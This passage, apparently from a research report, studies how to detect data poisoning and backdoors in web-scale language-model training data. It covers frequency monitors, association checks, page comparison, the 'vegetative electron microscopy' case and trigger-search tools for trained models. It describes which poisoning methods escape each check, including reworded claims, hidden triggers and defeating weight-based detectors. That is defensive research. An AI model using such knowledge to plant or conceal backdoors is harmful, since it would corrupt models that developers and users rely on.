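The 1 subtracted each month pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. In this example, the total grows by 1.5 a month and passes 10 in the seventh month. If monthly scores are normally distributed, an alarm level of 10 gives very roughly one false alarm by chance in 2 billion monthly checks. The disadvantage is that a developer could have trained on six poisoned snapshots before the alarm.

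### From flagged n-grams to a decision

A single repeated sentence raises many alarms. If 250 documents contain the same 12-word sentence, all eight of its 5-grams surge at once. The monitor can combine two flagged n-grams into one group when they mostly occur in the same documents, measured by

overlap = documents containing both ÷ documents containing either.

The overlap for the eight 5-grams is close to 1, so a reviewer sees one group instead of eight alarms. The software then retrieves the pages that contain these 5-grams, along with their addresses, crawl dates and earlier versions.

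This table shows how to calculate the number of groups worth reviewing. The rates are invented for illustration. The calculation starts with 20,000 unpoisoned groups and 5 poisoned ones in a month.

| After this stage | Innocent groups | Poisoned groups | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 20,000 | 5 | 0.02% |
| One-year baseline | 2,000 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Checks on domains and templates | 400 | 4 | 1.0% |
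| Match with known news and products | 100 | 4 | 3.8% |

At 15 minutes each, the remaining 104 groups would take 26 hours to review. A company training a large model can spare that time, even though 96% of the alarms are false. If only one of the groups were poisoned, precision would be about 1%, but the review would take almost as long. However, the extra checks also wrongly removed one poisoned group.

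Holding flagged pages back until they are reviewed is more sensible than excluding them all. The developer can train on the rest of the snapshot, release harmless groups after review and keep confirmed poison for testing filters. If each of the 20,000 groups had 500 documents, excluding every flagged page would remove 10 million pages, or about 0.5% of the August 2026 archive. Those pages would include much of the month's news and nearly every new product, which is the content that makes recent text valuable.

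Finding the pages behind a surge also lets reviewers see whether different people wrote about a real event in their own words, or whether the same odd passage appeared on unrelated pages within a few days. A count alone can't show this. Reviewers would never see poison that repeats no distinctive wording, because it causes no surge in n-gram counts.

### Counting trillions of n-grams

An exact table of every n-gram is very large. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 TB. Two kinds of data structure need less storage.

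A count-min sketch stores approximate counts in a fixed amount of memory. It has several rows of counters, and each row has its own hash function. For each n-gram it reads, the software uses these functions to choose one counter in each row, then adds 1 to each chosen counter. To look up an n-gram's count, the software takes the smallest value among that n-gram's counters. Different n-grams sometimes share a counter, so the result can be too high but never too low.

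With w counters in each of d rows and N n-grams read in total, the overestimate is larger than

e × N ÷ w

with a probability of at most e^(−d), where e is about 2.718. For 2 trillion n-grams, five rows of about 217 billion counters would keep the overestimate to 25 or less more than 99% of the time. One byte per counter is enough if the software stops counting at 255, so the sketch would take about 1.1 TB of memory for each length of n-gram.

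Because the sketch never undercounts, the monitor can use it to list candidate n-grams without missing any that occurred at least 30 times. A second pass through the text then counts only those candidates exactly, and can also record the documents and domains where they appear.

The other option is to index the whole text. Liu and colleagues use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so finding the first and last gives the count, however long the phrase is. Their index takes 7 bytes per token. Building it for 1.4 trillion tokens took about 10 TB of disk and two days on a 128-core machine. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

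*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes three consecutive Common Crawl releases from early 2025. Its compressed index is 44% the size of the text.

| Release | Extracted text | Time on one machine | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 9.1 TB | 11.8 days | 4.0 TB |
| February 2025 | 8.2 TB | 10.6 days | 3.6 TB |
| March 2025 | 10.4 TB | 13.6 days | 4.6 TB |

One machine with 128 virtual processors and 2 TiB of memory could therefore keep up with monthly releases. If it rented for 10 dollars an hour, indexing each release would cost about 3,000 dollars. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would take 1,200 machine-days.

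Compression makes searches slower. Counting a 20-character phrase in the January release takes about 0.6 seconds, so a billion searches run one after another would take roughly 20 years. The faster index would need about 230 days for the same searches. It is therefore better to find suspicious n-grams with sketches and use indexes to examine them. Retrieving a 3,000-character passage takes 3.3 seconds, so retrieving 250 would take about 14 minutes.

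The compressed index also finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, so a developer who wants its counts to agree with the monitor's must normalise the text before indexing it. It is slow at finding documents that contain two phrases together, a search the monitor needs for grouping. The original index does this efficiently, or the software can save lists of documents during the second counting pass.

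### The nearest published work

The closest existing system seems to be one that Xu and colleagues built to track benchmark contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. They search each crawl for the questions in 24 standard tests, publish the results, and plan to add new crawls as they appear. This is easier than looking for poison because they already know which strings to search for, while a poisoning monitor has to find a phrase that isn't known in advance.

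Their results show how much exact wording can vary between neighbouring crawls. They found 2.7% of the sampled passages from SQuAD, a reading test, in the January 2025 release and 33.0% in the February release. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure fell from 5.5% to 0.8%.

They count a passage as found if at least 80% of its 50-character pieces occur anywhere in the crawl, even once. One page with a copy of the test can therefore account for hundreds of matches, and they traced most of the GSM8K matches in the January release to a single dataset derived from it. A frequency monitor would not flag these phrases, because a rise from zero to one is far below the threshold. But it could flag phrases from a single website if the crawler reaches thousands of near-identical pages there for the first time.

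Testing the monitor directly would take fairly little compute because it requires no model training. Researchers could privately copy two consecutive snapshots, add harmless marker phrases to the later one in known amounts, and count how many benign groups a reviewer would have to examine before finding the markers.

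## Frequency shifts measured in real text: surging words in biomedical abstracts and a nonsense phrase

Researchers have measured frequency changes in real text, though not to look for poisoning. One well-documented change affected hundreds of words in more than a tenth of biomedical abstracts, and another involved a single meaningless phrase in about two dozen papers. There is no sign that anyone was trying to influence a model in either case.

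### Chatbot vocabulary in biomedical abstracts

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many scientists began using chatbots to write or polish their papers. Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delves" and "crucial". *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the frequency of such words to estimate how many abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, were written or polished with a chatbot. Its method comes from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

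Their corpus had 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They defined a word's frequency as the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. To get the expected frequency for 2024, they extended the most recent trend by two years:

expected frequency in 2024 = frequency in 2022 + 2 × (frequency in 2022 − frequency in 2021).

For example, a word found in 4% of abstracts in 2021 and 5% in 2022 has an expected frequency of 7% in 2024. If a word became less common between 2021 and 2022, they set the second term to zero, so the expected frequency was never below the 2022 frequency. They left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected that year's abstracts.

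The researchers measured each word's rise with the same gap and ratio as the study of engineering abstracts, and called them the excess gap and the excess ratio. "Delves" had an excess ratio of 28, so it appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as the trend predicted. "Potential" was already common and had an excess gap of 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this comes to

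0.052 × 1,500,000 = 78,000

more abstracts containing "potential" than expected.

The gap also gives a minimum for how many abstracts chatbots had altered. If a share of the abstracts went through a chatbot and the rest kept their expected frequency, then

gap = share altered × (frequency in altered abstracts − expected frequency).

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the share is at least as large as the gap. If chatbots caused the whole rise in "potential", they altered at least 5.2% of the abstracts.

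Combining words raises this minimum, because an altered abstract that lacks one of them may contain another. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a set of 291 rarer style words and got a gap of 13.6%. A separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%. They averaged the two and concluded that chatbots had altered at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The agreement is reassuring, although both figures depend on the same two baseline years. An earlier version of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), used abstracts up to June 2024 and put the minimum at about 11%.

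### Compared with the pandemic

Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for every year from 2013 to see whether 2024 was unusual. They counted a word as "excess" if its gap was above 1 percentage point or its ratio was above a threshold that depended on how common the word was.

| | 2021, the pandemic peak | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess words | 190 | 454 |
| Typical kind | Subject words, such as "respiratory" | Style words, such as "notably" |
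| Abstracts affected, at least | 6.9% | 13.5% |

The 6.9% is the combined gap for "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars".

From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above 1 percentage point, but some had high ratios. "Ebola" reached 9.9 in 2015, and "zika" reached 40.4 in 2017. The ratio for "zika" was higher than the one for "delves", so a monitor that ranked words by ratio alone would have put a word from a disease outbreak above the clearest sign of chatbot writing.

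To separate the two kinds of surge, the researchers labelled all 900 words that had been in excess in any year as style or subject words, without seeing which year each came from. For 12 years of biomedical research, that list is short enough to review by hand, which is encouraging for a monitor that relies on human review. But the researchers were looking for large changes, and a search for small ones would produce a longer list.

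### A higher estimate in 2026

The 13.5% is only a minimum, and a later study by two members of the team suggests it was far too low. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.19 million open-access papers published from 2017 to 2025. They projected each word's frequency from five years of data, 2018 to 2022, and replaced the gap with a tighter bound:

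share altered ≥ gap ÷ (1 − expected frequency).

For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. The gap is 17 percentage points, and dividing 0.17 by 0.67 puts the minimum share of altered abstracts at 25%. The new bound is higher because a third of the altered abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so they don't add to the gap.

Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for the set of marker words that gave the highest bound, and used that bound as their estimate. The estimate was 31% of abstracts for 2024 and 68% for December 2025. For full papers, where a chatbot might have altered any section, it was 89% in December 2025.

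Holzwarth and colleagues say the earlier figure was lower because gaps consistently underestimate chatbot use. That probably explains most of the difference, although the two studies also used different collections of papers. The researchers tested their new method on 100,000 simulated texts a year with known amounts of chatbot use, and their estimates came within 2 percentage points of the true values. However, the simulated human writers never changed their vocabulary. Real writers may pick up chatbot words, or avoid them now that they are notorious, and a projection from 2022 gets less reliable each year. The researchers acknowledge this and point to a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used chatbots for help with writing.

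### What made the change easy to detect

The shift was detectable mainly because chatbots altered so many abstracts. If they had altered only one in 10,000, no word's frequency gap could have exceeded 0.01 percentage points. The altered abstracts also shared a vocabulary regardless of subject, so hundreds of thousands of papers on unrelated diseases raised the frequency of the same few hundred words.

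The researchers also had many earlier years of data, which showed how much word frequencies normally change, although the projection used only two years. They knew when ChatGPT came out, so they could choose baseline years that it hadn't affected. Somebody looking for poisoned text wouldn't know when the poisoning began, and might include poisoned snapshots in the baseline.

Two years is a short baseline for rare words. When the trend is rising, the formula works out to three times the 2022 frequency minus twice the 2021 frequency. If the two years vary independently by chance, the error in the projection is

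√(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6

times the error in a single year's frequency. A word in 150 abstracts a year varies by about 12 from chance alone, so its projection could easily be off by 44. That hardly matters for "delves", but it could hide a small planted increase. The five-year baseline in the newer study reduces the problem.

Finally, PubMed abstracts are unusually uniform. They are short English summaries of research, and the team kept only those between 250 and 4,000 characters long. Even so, the team needed more than 100 search patterns to remove text such as copyright lines and "How to cite this article" from nearly 287,000 abstracts. When a journal starts adding such a line to its abstracts, the words in that line surge. Web pages have far more varied boilerplate, and no team could write a pattern for every website.

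Even in this tidy corpus, the mix of sources affects word frequencies. Holzwarth and colleagues found that in 2022, 92% of full papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of a fixed set of marker words, compared with 79% from other countries. If the first group had published a larger share of the papers, the overall percentage would have risen without any chatbots.

Splitting a corpus by source can make a concentrated change much easier to see. Kobak and colleagues found a minimum of 41% among computation papers from China, three times the overall figure. Poisoned text concentrated in one part of the web would likewise stand out more if that part were counted separately.

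### Thousands of times larger than most poisoning

The next table compares the 13.5% with the poisoned shares from the experiments described earlier.

| Poisoning experiment | Poisoned share of tokens | The 13.5% is larger by a factor of | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main experiments | 0.1% | 135 | About two |
| Alber and colleagues, vaccine misinformation | 0.001% | 13,500 | About four |
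| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents in the largest corpus | 0.00016% | About 84,000 | About five |

The comparison is rough because the 13.5% is a share of documents, and a chatbot may have changed only a few words in each. But this difference in units can't account for a factor of thousands.

The method would have missed a small attack for another reason. If 250 of a year's 1.5 million abstracts contained a new trigger word, its frequency would be 0.017%, a sixtieth of the 1-percentage-point gap that made a word count as excess. The ratio wouldn't help in the first year, because Kobak and colleagues considered only words that appeared in more than 0.01% of abstracts in both the current year and the year before. This rule removes misspellings and other noise, but also any word that has only just appeared. They counted only single words of at least four letters, so they would not have counted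 a trigger made of several ordinary words.

These choices suited a search for a broad change in style. A poisoning monitor would have to count phrases and keep the new ones. For a new phrase, 250 occurrences are well above the G² detection limit.

### A phrase that means nothing

There is no such thing as "vegetative electron microscopy", though scientists do use scanning electron microscopes. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper on wastewater and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum where readers discuss published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, then searched Google Scholar and found the phrase in several other papers, most of which had authors from Iran. By February 2025, a search returned nearly two dozen papers containing it, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

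Magazinov suspected a scanning error. A 1959 article printed in two columns has "vegetative" in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that reads straight across the page joins them. He suggested that an AI model might have learned the phrase from the scanned text and repeated it in papers that others then plagiarised.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes two separate errors. The first is the faulty scanning of two articles from the 1950s. The second is a translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and the phrase appeared in English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019. A 2025 Retraction Watch article also raised the possibility that the phrase began as a typing error in Farsi.

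The translation error is the better explanation for the early papers. OpenAI released GPT-3, the first model known to produce the phrase, in 2020, so it can't have written papers from 2017 and 2019. For later papers, it is hard to tell whether the phrase came from a chatbot, a mistranslation or another paper.

Some of the papers may still be fraudulent. The wastewater paper, which Springer Nature has since retracted, matched an online advertisement selling places on its author list. But a business that sells fake papers has no obvious reason to want a model to learn a meaningless phrase.

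### Tracing it through the models

Snoswell and colleagues couldn't search the training data of commercial models, so they gave the models passages from the scanned articles and checked how each one continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error years later. In one test of a GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most probable continuations all contained the phrase.

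The researchers then compared developers' disclosures about their training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl as a source for GPT-3.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase from its training data, but weaker evidence about the source, because GPT-3 also has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models memorise more. The prompts came from the articles themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often a chatbot would suggest the phrase to a scientist describing a new experiment.

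A direct search of the crawls GPT-3 was trained on would be more convincing, but nobody seems to have published one, so it is unknown how often the phrase occurred in GPT-3's training data. An index like the one Xu and colleagues built for recent crawls would make counting it routine.

### Twenty-two papers

In April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers containing the phrase. Even if all 22 had come out in one year and PubMed had indexed them all, they would make up about 0.0015% of that year's PubMed papers. Counting single words would not reveal the phrase, because biologists often write "vegetative" and "electron microscopy" separately and only the combination is unusual.

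Correct writing never contains the nonsense phrase, so anyone who finds it can try to trace the error to its source, which may be a single scanned page. A surge in "crucial" can't be traced this way, because correct writing uses that word too. Kobak and colleagues could estimate the share of abstracts that chatbots had altered, but couldn't identify which ones.

A frequency monitor would probably still have missed the phrase. A new phrase needs 26 documents to reach the G² threshold of 36, so the 22 papers would have fallen short even if they had all entered the same snapshot, and they actually appeared over several years. The scanned articles may also have been online since before the first snapshot, which would have made their copies of the phrase part of the baseline. The first clear surge may well have come in 2025, when journalists began writing about the phrase.

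A lower threshold would catch phrases this rare, but it would also flag vast numbers of harmless ones, since most long phrases in any text are new or nearly new. The Russian chemist noticed this one because he knew it made no sense, but reviewers and editors at several journals missed it. When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about one paper, a spokesperson said the editor considered the phrase an acceptable short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction. A reviewer checking a monitor's alarms could also mistake a nonsense phrase for a real technical term, especially in an unfamiliar field.

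Once someone has identified a phrase, finding more copies is easy. The Problematic Paper Screener, which searches 130 million articles a week for known signs of fraud, now checks for this phrase. A developer could search each new snapshot for known phrases in the same way, however rarely they appear. But Snoswell and colleagues warn that automatically removing every page with the phrase would also remove articles that explain the error, including their own.

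## What frequency monitoring misses, and which other checks cover it

Schuster and colleagues considered frequency monitoring as a defence in 2020 and concluded that it wouldn't stop their attack. The attack targeted word embeddings, an older technique than language models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. By adding text to copies of Wikipedia and Twitter corpora, the researchers changed which words the software treated as related. In one test, the median rank of a chosen résumé in a search engine's results rose from 88th to first.

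New words often surge in frequency for harmless reasons, and the attack barely changed the counts of common words. It raised the targeted word's count by at most 13% in the search test and at most 3% in a translation test.

If two snapshots are the same size, a 13% rise pushes G² above 36 for any word with more than about 4,500 occurrences, so frequency monitoring can detect it. But a monitor that ignores rises below 10% would miss the 3% rise, and most of the increases were smaller than these maximums.

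Schuster and colleagues thought a perplexity filter was more promising, because their planted text was ungrammatical. A filter using GPT-2 removed 80% of the planted text, but also 20% of the genuine tweets. The researchers then tested three versions of the attack that read more naturally. The table shows the average similarity between an invented word and its target (maximum 1), before and after a filter discards the worst-scoring half of the corpus.

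| Planted text | Amount needed | Similarity before filter | Similarity after filter | Genuine text lost to remove 80% of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not concealed | 1 (reference) | 0.80 | 0.21 | 20% |
| Concealed, three versions | 1.3 to 2.4 times as much | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.63 | 50% to 70% |

Concealment made the attack weaker and more laborious, but it made filtering harder by a much larger margin. Few developers would throw away half of their corpus to remove most of a poison they aren't sure is there. These numbers come from 20 target words and 2 million tweets, and embeddings depend on word counts more directly than language models do, so the results point to a risk for language models more than they predict its size.

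### Common words

Frequency monitoring misses a few hundred extra occurrences of a word that already appears millions of times, because they fall within the word's normal variation. This gap matters more for belief manipulation, where the planted text has to name a well-known company or person, than for backdoors. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) point out in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that a common trigger would go off by accident, which makes the backdoor easy to notice, and that later training would tend to overwrite it.

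The remedy is to look at what accompanies a word as well as how often it appears. Kurita and colleagues did this for text classifiers with backdoors in their parameters. They inserted every word in the vocabulary into sample texts, measured how often it flipped the classifier's output, and plotted that rate against the word's normal frequency. For film reviews and offensive posts, the triggers stood out as rare words with very high flip rates. They stood out less clearly for spam emails, where the backdoor itself worked less well.

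A developer could apply the same idea to a corpus before training:

association = share of documents with the phrase that show a behaviour ÷ share of all documents that show it.

Suppose a phrase appears in 1 million documents, and 0.1% of all documents contain a stretch of gibberish. About 1,000 of the documents with the phrase should then contain gibberish. If 250 poisoned documents pair the phrase with gibberish, the total rises to 1,250. The phrase's own count has grown by only 0.025%, but the association has gone from 1 to 1.25, and the excess is

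250 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 7.9

standard deviations. The G² threshold of 36 corresponds to 6, so this would raise an alarm. Genuine gibberish probably clusters on certain sites and topics, which would make the real margin smaller. The developer also has to decide in advance which behaviours to look for, and each one adds another round of tests.

*SCOUT* (2025) describes an association filter for the labelled examples used in fine-tuning. The developer trains a temporary model, measures how strongly each word affects its predictions, and removes the examples that contain suspiciously influential words before training the final model. The filter is meant to catch triggers that fit their context, because older filters look for words that seem out of place. Pretraining text has no labels, so the method would need an adaptation like the one above, and nobody seems to have tested that on a web-scale corpus.

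### Reworded claims

If every copy of a false claim uses different words, frequency monitoring misses them because no n-gram becomes noticeably more frequent. A perplexity filter misses the copies too, because they are ordinary prose.

Filters that judge training examples one by one have also done badly against subtle poison in fine-tuning data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a classifier trained to sort examples into clean text and four kinds of poison, with 12,000 labelled examples of each class. It was right only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A developer screening web-scale data for an unknown attack would have no labelled examples of it to train on.

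Another approach discards the examples that are hardest for a model to predict. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the poison trained a model to refuse certain requests. The researchers discarded the hardest half of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 100 of which were poisoned, and removed only 48% of the poison. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. They suggest that the model could already refuse requests, so the poisoned examples weren't especially hard to predict.

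*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that CUBE, a filter that looks for clusters of similar examples, has almost no effect when an attack uses several triggers.

The most promising check for reworded claims on the web relies on when the text appeared rather than how it is worded. Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of the same page from different crawls. If the March copy of the tomato blight thread has six replies and the April copy has seven, the seventh is new. The software would match pages by address, extract their text in the same way, and mark each passage missing from the earlier copy. The developer could then filter those passages more strictly or hold them back for a few months.

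About 1.4 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive were at addresses it had crawled before. If 3.4% of those pages have comments, the share Graf and colleagues found, about 49 million pages would need to be compared with their earlier copies. That is far less work than reading the whole archive, though some earlier copies may be years old.

Counting the new passages separately would also help the frequency monitor detect poison that contains common phrases. Suppose 1% of a snapshot is text recently added to old pages, and a phrase is as common there as elsewhere. If it occurs 74,000 times in the whole snapshot, it occurs about 740 times in the added text. That is roughly the highest normal count at which 250 extra occurrences stand out. The monitor could therefore detect those extra occurrences for phrases up to 100 times as common as it could by counting the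 whole snapshot, provided all the poison is in the added text.

Nobody has tested page comparison against poisoning. It doesn't work on the third of pages that are new to the crawl, and a busy forum changes so much that nearly everything on it would count as suspicious. A redesign could also make old text look new.

Graf and colleagues also suggest treating comments separately from the main text, and giving less weight to pages with open comment forms. If 23% of the pages with comments accept them without an account, the second measure would affect about

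3.4% × 23% ≈ 0.8%

of crawled pages. Most of them would be harmless, but a developer could afford to use them less.

### Copies hidden inside different pages

Treating comments separately would also fix near-duplicate detection, which works poorly when a copied passage is a small part of each page. Graf and colleagues added a filter that removes duplicate documents, and it did not change how many planted comments survived.

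Their comments averaged 37.5 words. Take two unrelated pages of 1,000 words that both carry the same 38-word comment. Each page has 996 5-grams, and the comment accounts for 34 that they share, so the overlap is

34 ÷ (996 + 996 − 34) ≈ 1.7%.

Those pages would not count as duplicates under any sensible threshold. If the software compares only the comments, the overlap is 100%. This comparison would also flag harmless repetition, such as "thanks for sharing" and automatic notices, so a developer would want to look at long comments that recur on unrelated sites.

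This check finds copied and lightly edited text, but finding claims that are reworded each time requires comparing their meaning. Alber and colleagues showed that a knowledge graph can do part of this comparison in medicine.

### Measuring a planted preference

A developer can also test the finished model for slanted beliefs, using the name-swap comparison that researchers use to measure attacks. In the largest model Graf and colleagues trained, 0.1% poison shifted the preference by 19 percentage points before post-training. To make a shift equal to three standard errors, a tester needs about

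questions = (3 × 0.5 ÷ shift)²,

which is 62 for a shift of 0.19. After post-training, the shift was only 2.6 points, and the same calculation gives about 3,300 questions. It is therefore much easier to find a slant before post-training, even though users never talk to that version of the model.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent and that the tester already knows how a clean model would answer. The tester might have to estimate the clean rate from last year's model, whose answers could differ for reasons other than poisoning. Choosing what to test is a larger problem. A developer could cover the best-known companies, medicines and politicians, but an attacker might choose a less prominent target, such as a regional bank.

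### Slow additions and a poisoned baseline

A phrase that accumulates gradually, or was already in the first snapshot, never rises sharply from one month to the next. The cumulative score described earlier covers gradual accumulation if the baseline is clean. Page comparison would also help because it dates every addition. The developer could then count how often a phrase appears in all the passages added over two years, instead of judging each month separately.

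If the poisoned text is older than the first snapshot, comparing snapshots won't reveal it. The association and near-duplicate checks still work, because they test for odd patterns within a single snapshot. Developers can also run new checks on old text, which is a good reason to keep the original crawls after filtering them.

Source records make such a search far more useful. For each passage, a developer could store its web address, the date a crawler first saw it, and whether a visitor to the site could have written it. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* that people who build models from untrusted public text need this kind of documentation. Once reviewers confirm that one page is poisoned, they can use the records to find other text from the same site or the same few weeks, and the models trained on it.

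Like hashes, though, records don't identify the first poisoned page, so another check has to find it.

### Poison that never mentions its trigger

A trigger that never appears in the corpus has no count to monitor. Wallace and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2020 on a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They added 50 poisoned examples to 67,439 genuine ones to make the program rate any review that named a certain James Bond film as positive. None of the 50 named the film, but the program misclassified 49% of the negative test reviews that did. The figure was 100% when the poisoned examples named the film, so leaving the name out weakened the attack. Accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

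In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) achieved something similar in pretraining. They wanted to help the publisher of a dataset prove that a company had trained on it. They trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The models learned to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, even though neither was in the corpus.

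Bouaziz and colleagues counted a response token as learned if it was among the model's 20 most probable predictions. A random token has a 20 in about 49,000 chance of meeting that criterion. For the largest model, the probability of matching as many tokens as it did by luck was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the poison left a trace, but not that the model would reliably write out the whole response. The secrets were strings of random tokens, so it is unclear whether the same approach could plant a meaningful instruction or belief.

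Although the trigger was missing, the poison itself was conspicuous. It consisted of unrelated words and fragments, and a standard quality classifier labelled every poisoned sample as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues say a perplexity filter would work too, but the number they give is puzzling. They report an average perplexity of 8.6, which would be normal for fluent English. They probably mean its logarithm, which would put the perplexity at about

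e^8.6 ≈ 5,400.

They don't report how much clean text either filter would have discarded. They also warn that later versions of the technique could be harder to spot.

Wallace and colleagues made poison that was closer to normal English and much harder to filter. They used GPT-2 to rank 6,970 training examples by perplexity and checked how many of the 50 poisoned ones were near the top. They also ranked the examples by how close the poisoned model's internal representation of each was to its representations of misclassified reviews containing the trigger.

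| Ranking method | Examples inspected | Poison found | Expected from a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 622 (9%) | 18 of 50 | about 4 |
| Closeness to misclassified reviews | 1,555 (22%) | 42 of 50 | about 11 |

Both methods were about four times as good as picking at random, but about 97% of what either method flagged was harmless. The second requires the defender to know the trigger already, so it can only help with cleanup after the trigger is discovered.

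Neither ranking would be practical for manual review of a web corpus. The Olmo 3 mix draws on 3.15 billion documents, and 9% of them is more than 280 million. A developer could delete that 9% automatically, but if the perplexity ranking caught poison at the same rate in this corpus, the deletion would remove only 36% of the poisoned documents. That would leave 160 out of 250, and the largest number that Souly and colleagues found harmless is 100.

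Wallace and colleagues also found that their classifier learned the task faster than the backdoor, so stopping training early gave some protection but lowered accuracy. Defenders can't measure an unknown attack, so they would find it hard to know when to stop. Developers who spend millions on pretraining are unlikely to end it early with so little to guide them.

### Looking for triggers in the finished model

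All of these filters leave some poison behind, so developers need to test the model as well. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) seem to have published the largest test set, in *ToxScreen*. They fine-tuned backdoors into about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tried to find the triggers as an auditor would. The auditor can see a model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

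Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. This simple method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three more elaborate searches, which used the model's gradients to build a trigger piece by piece, never found one and kept producing general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

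The result depends on the fact that the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates. Testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million answers, which is affordable. Testing every pair of those tokens would take

24,000² × 150 ≈ 86 billion.

A frequency monitor could supply the candidates here. In the earlier example, 104 groups of phrases remained after a month's automatic checks. Trying one phrase from each group on 150 prompts would take only 15,600 answers, and even the 20,000 groups from before those checks would take only 3 million. A phrase that set off bad behaviour would be much stronger evidence of poisoning than a surge alone. Combining the two methods in this way is a suggestion, and no trial of it has been published.

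Other tests don't need a list of candidates. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner looks for pieces of poisoned text that a model has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of six models that write insecure code. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion parameters.

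The scanner may work less well when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor connected with Harry Potter. Of 512 passages the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that passage wouldn't have triggered it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched model parameters for the backdoor trigger without running the model. The top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method failed both times the attacker trained the model specifically to defeat it. That attacker controlled the training process, which someone who plants text on websites does not, so the failure is more worrying for people who download a stranger's model than for a developer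 checking its own.

A model can also be monitored while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could detect when a planted backdoor was about to act. They ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, without anyone needing to know the trigger. Researchers had deliberately installed the backdoors in those tests, and one that arises from scattered web text might produce different internal activity.

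Most of these tests look for a distinct trigger, and *BackFlush* (2026) argues that existing detectors therefore don't generalise to misinformation. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. However, they noticed that many of their poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak in general, which might alert an auditor.

### Which check for which poison

The table pairs each kind of poison with the check that seems most likely to catch it. The evidence is strongest for crude text and for backdoors with a short, fixed trigger. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuned models or small classifiers.

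| Type of poison | Expected frequency signal | Best complementary check | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a new, repeated trigger | Clear surge | Try the flagged phrases on the trained model | Good for ranking candidates in about 800 fine-tuned models (Hughes and colleagues); no trial with a monitor |
| Backdoor with a common phrase as its trigger | Little or none | Association between the phrase and a behaviour | Limited: worked on two of three classifier datasets (Kurita and colleagues) |
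| The same comment on many different pages | Surge if there are enough copies | Near-duplicate detection on comments alone | Calculation only |
| Reworded claim in comments | Little or none | Comparing the same page across crawls | Untested proposal (Graf and colleagues) |
| Slanted belief about a known pair of rivals | Little or none | Name-swap questions before post-training | Moderate: the measure detects planted slants, but testers must guess the subject |
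| Gradual additions | Small monthly rises | Cumulative scores and dated page additions | Calculation only |
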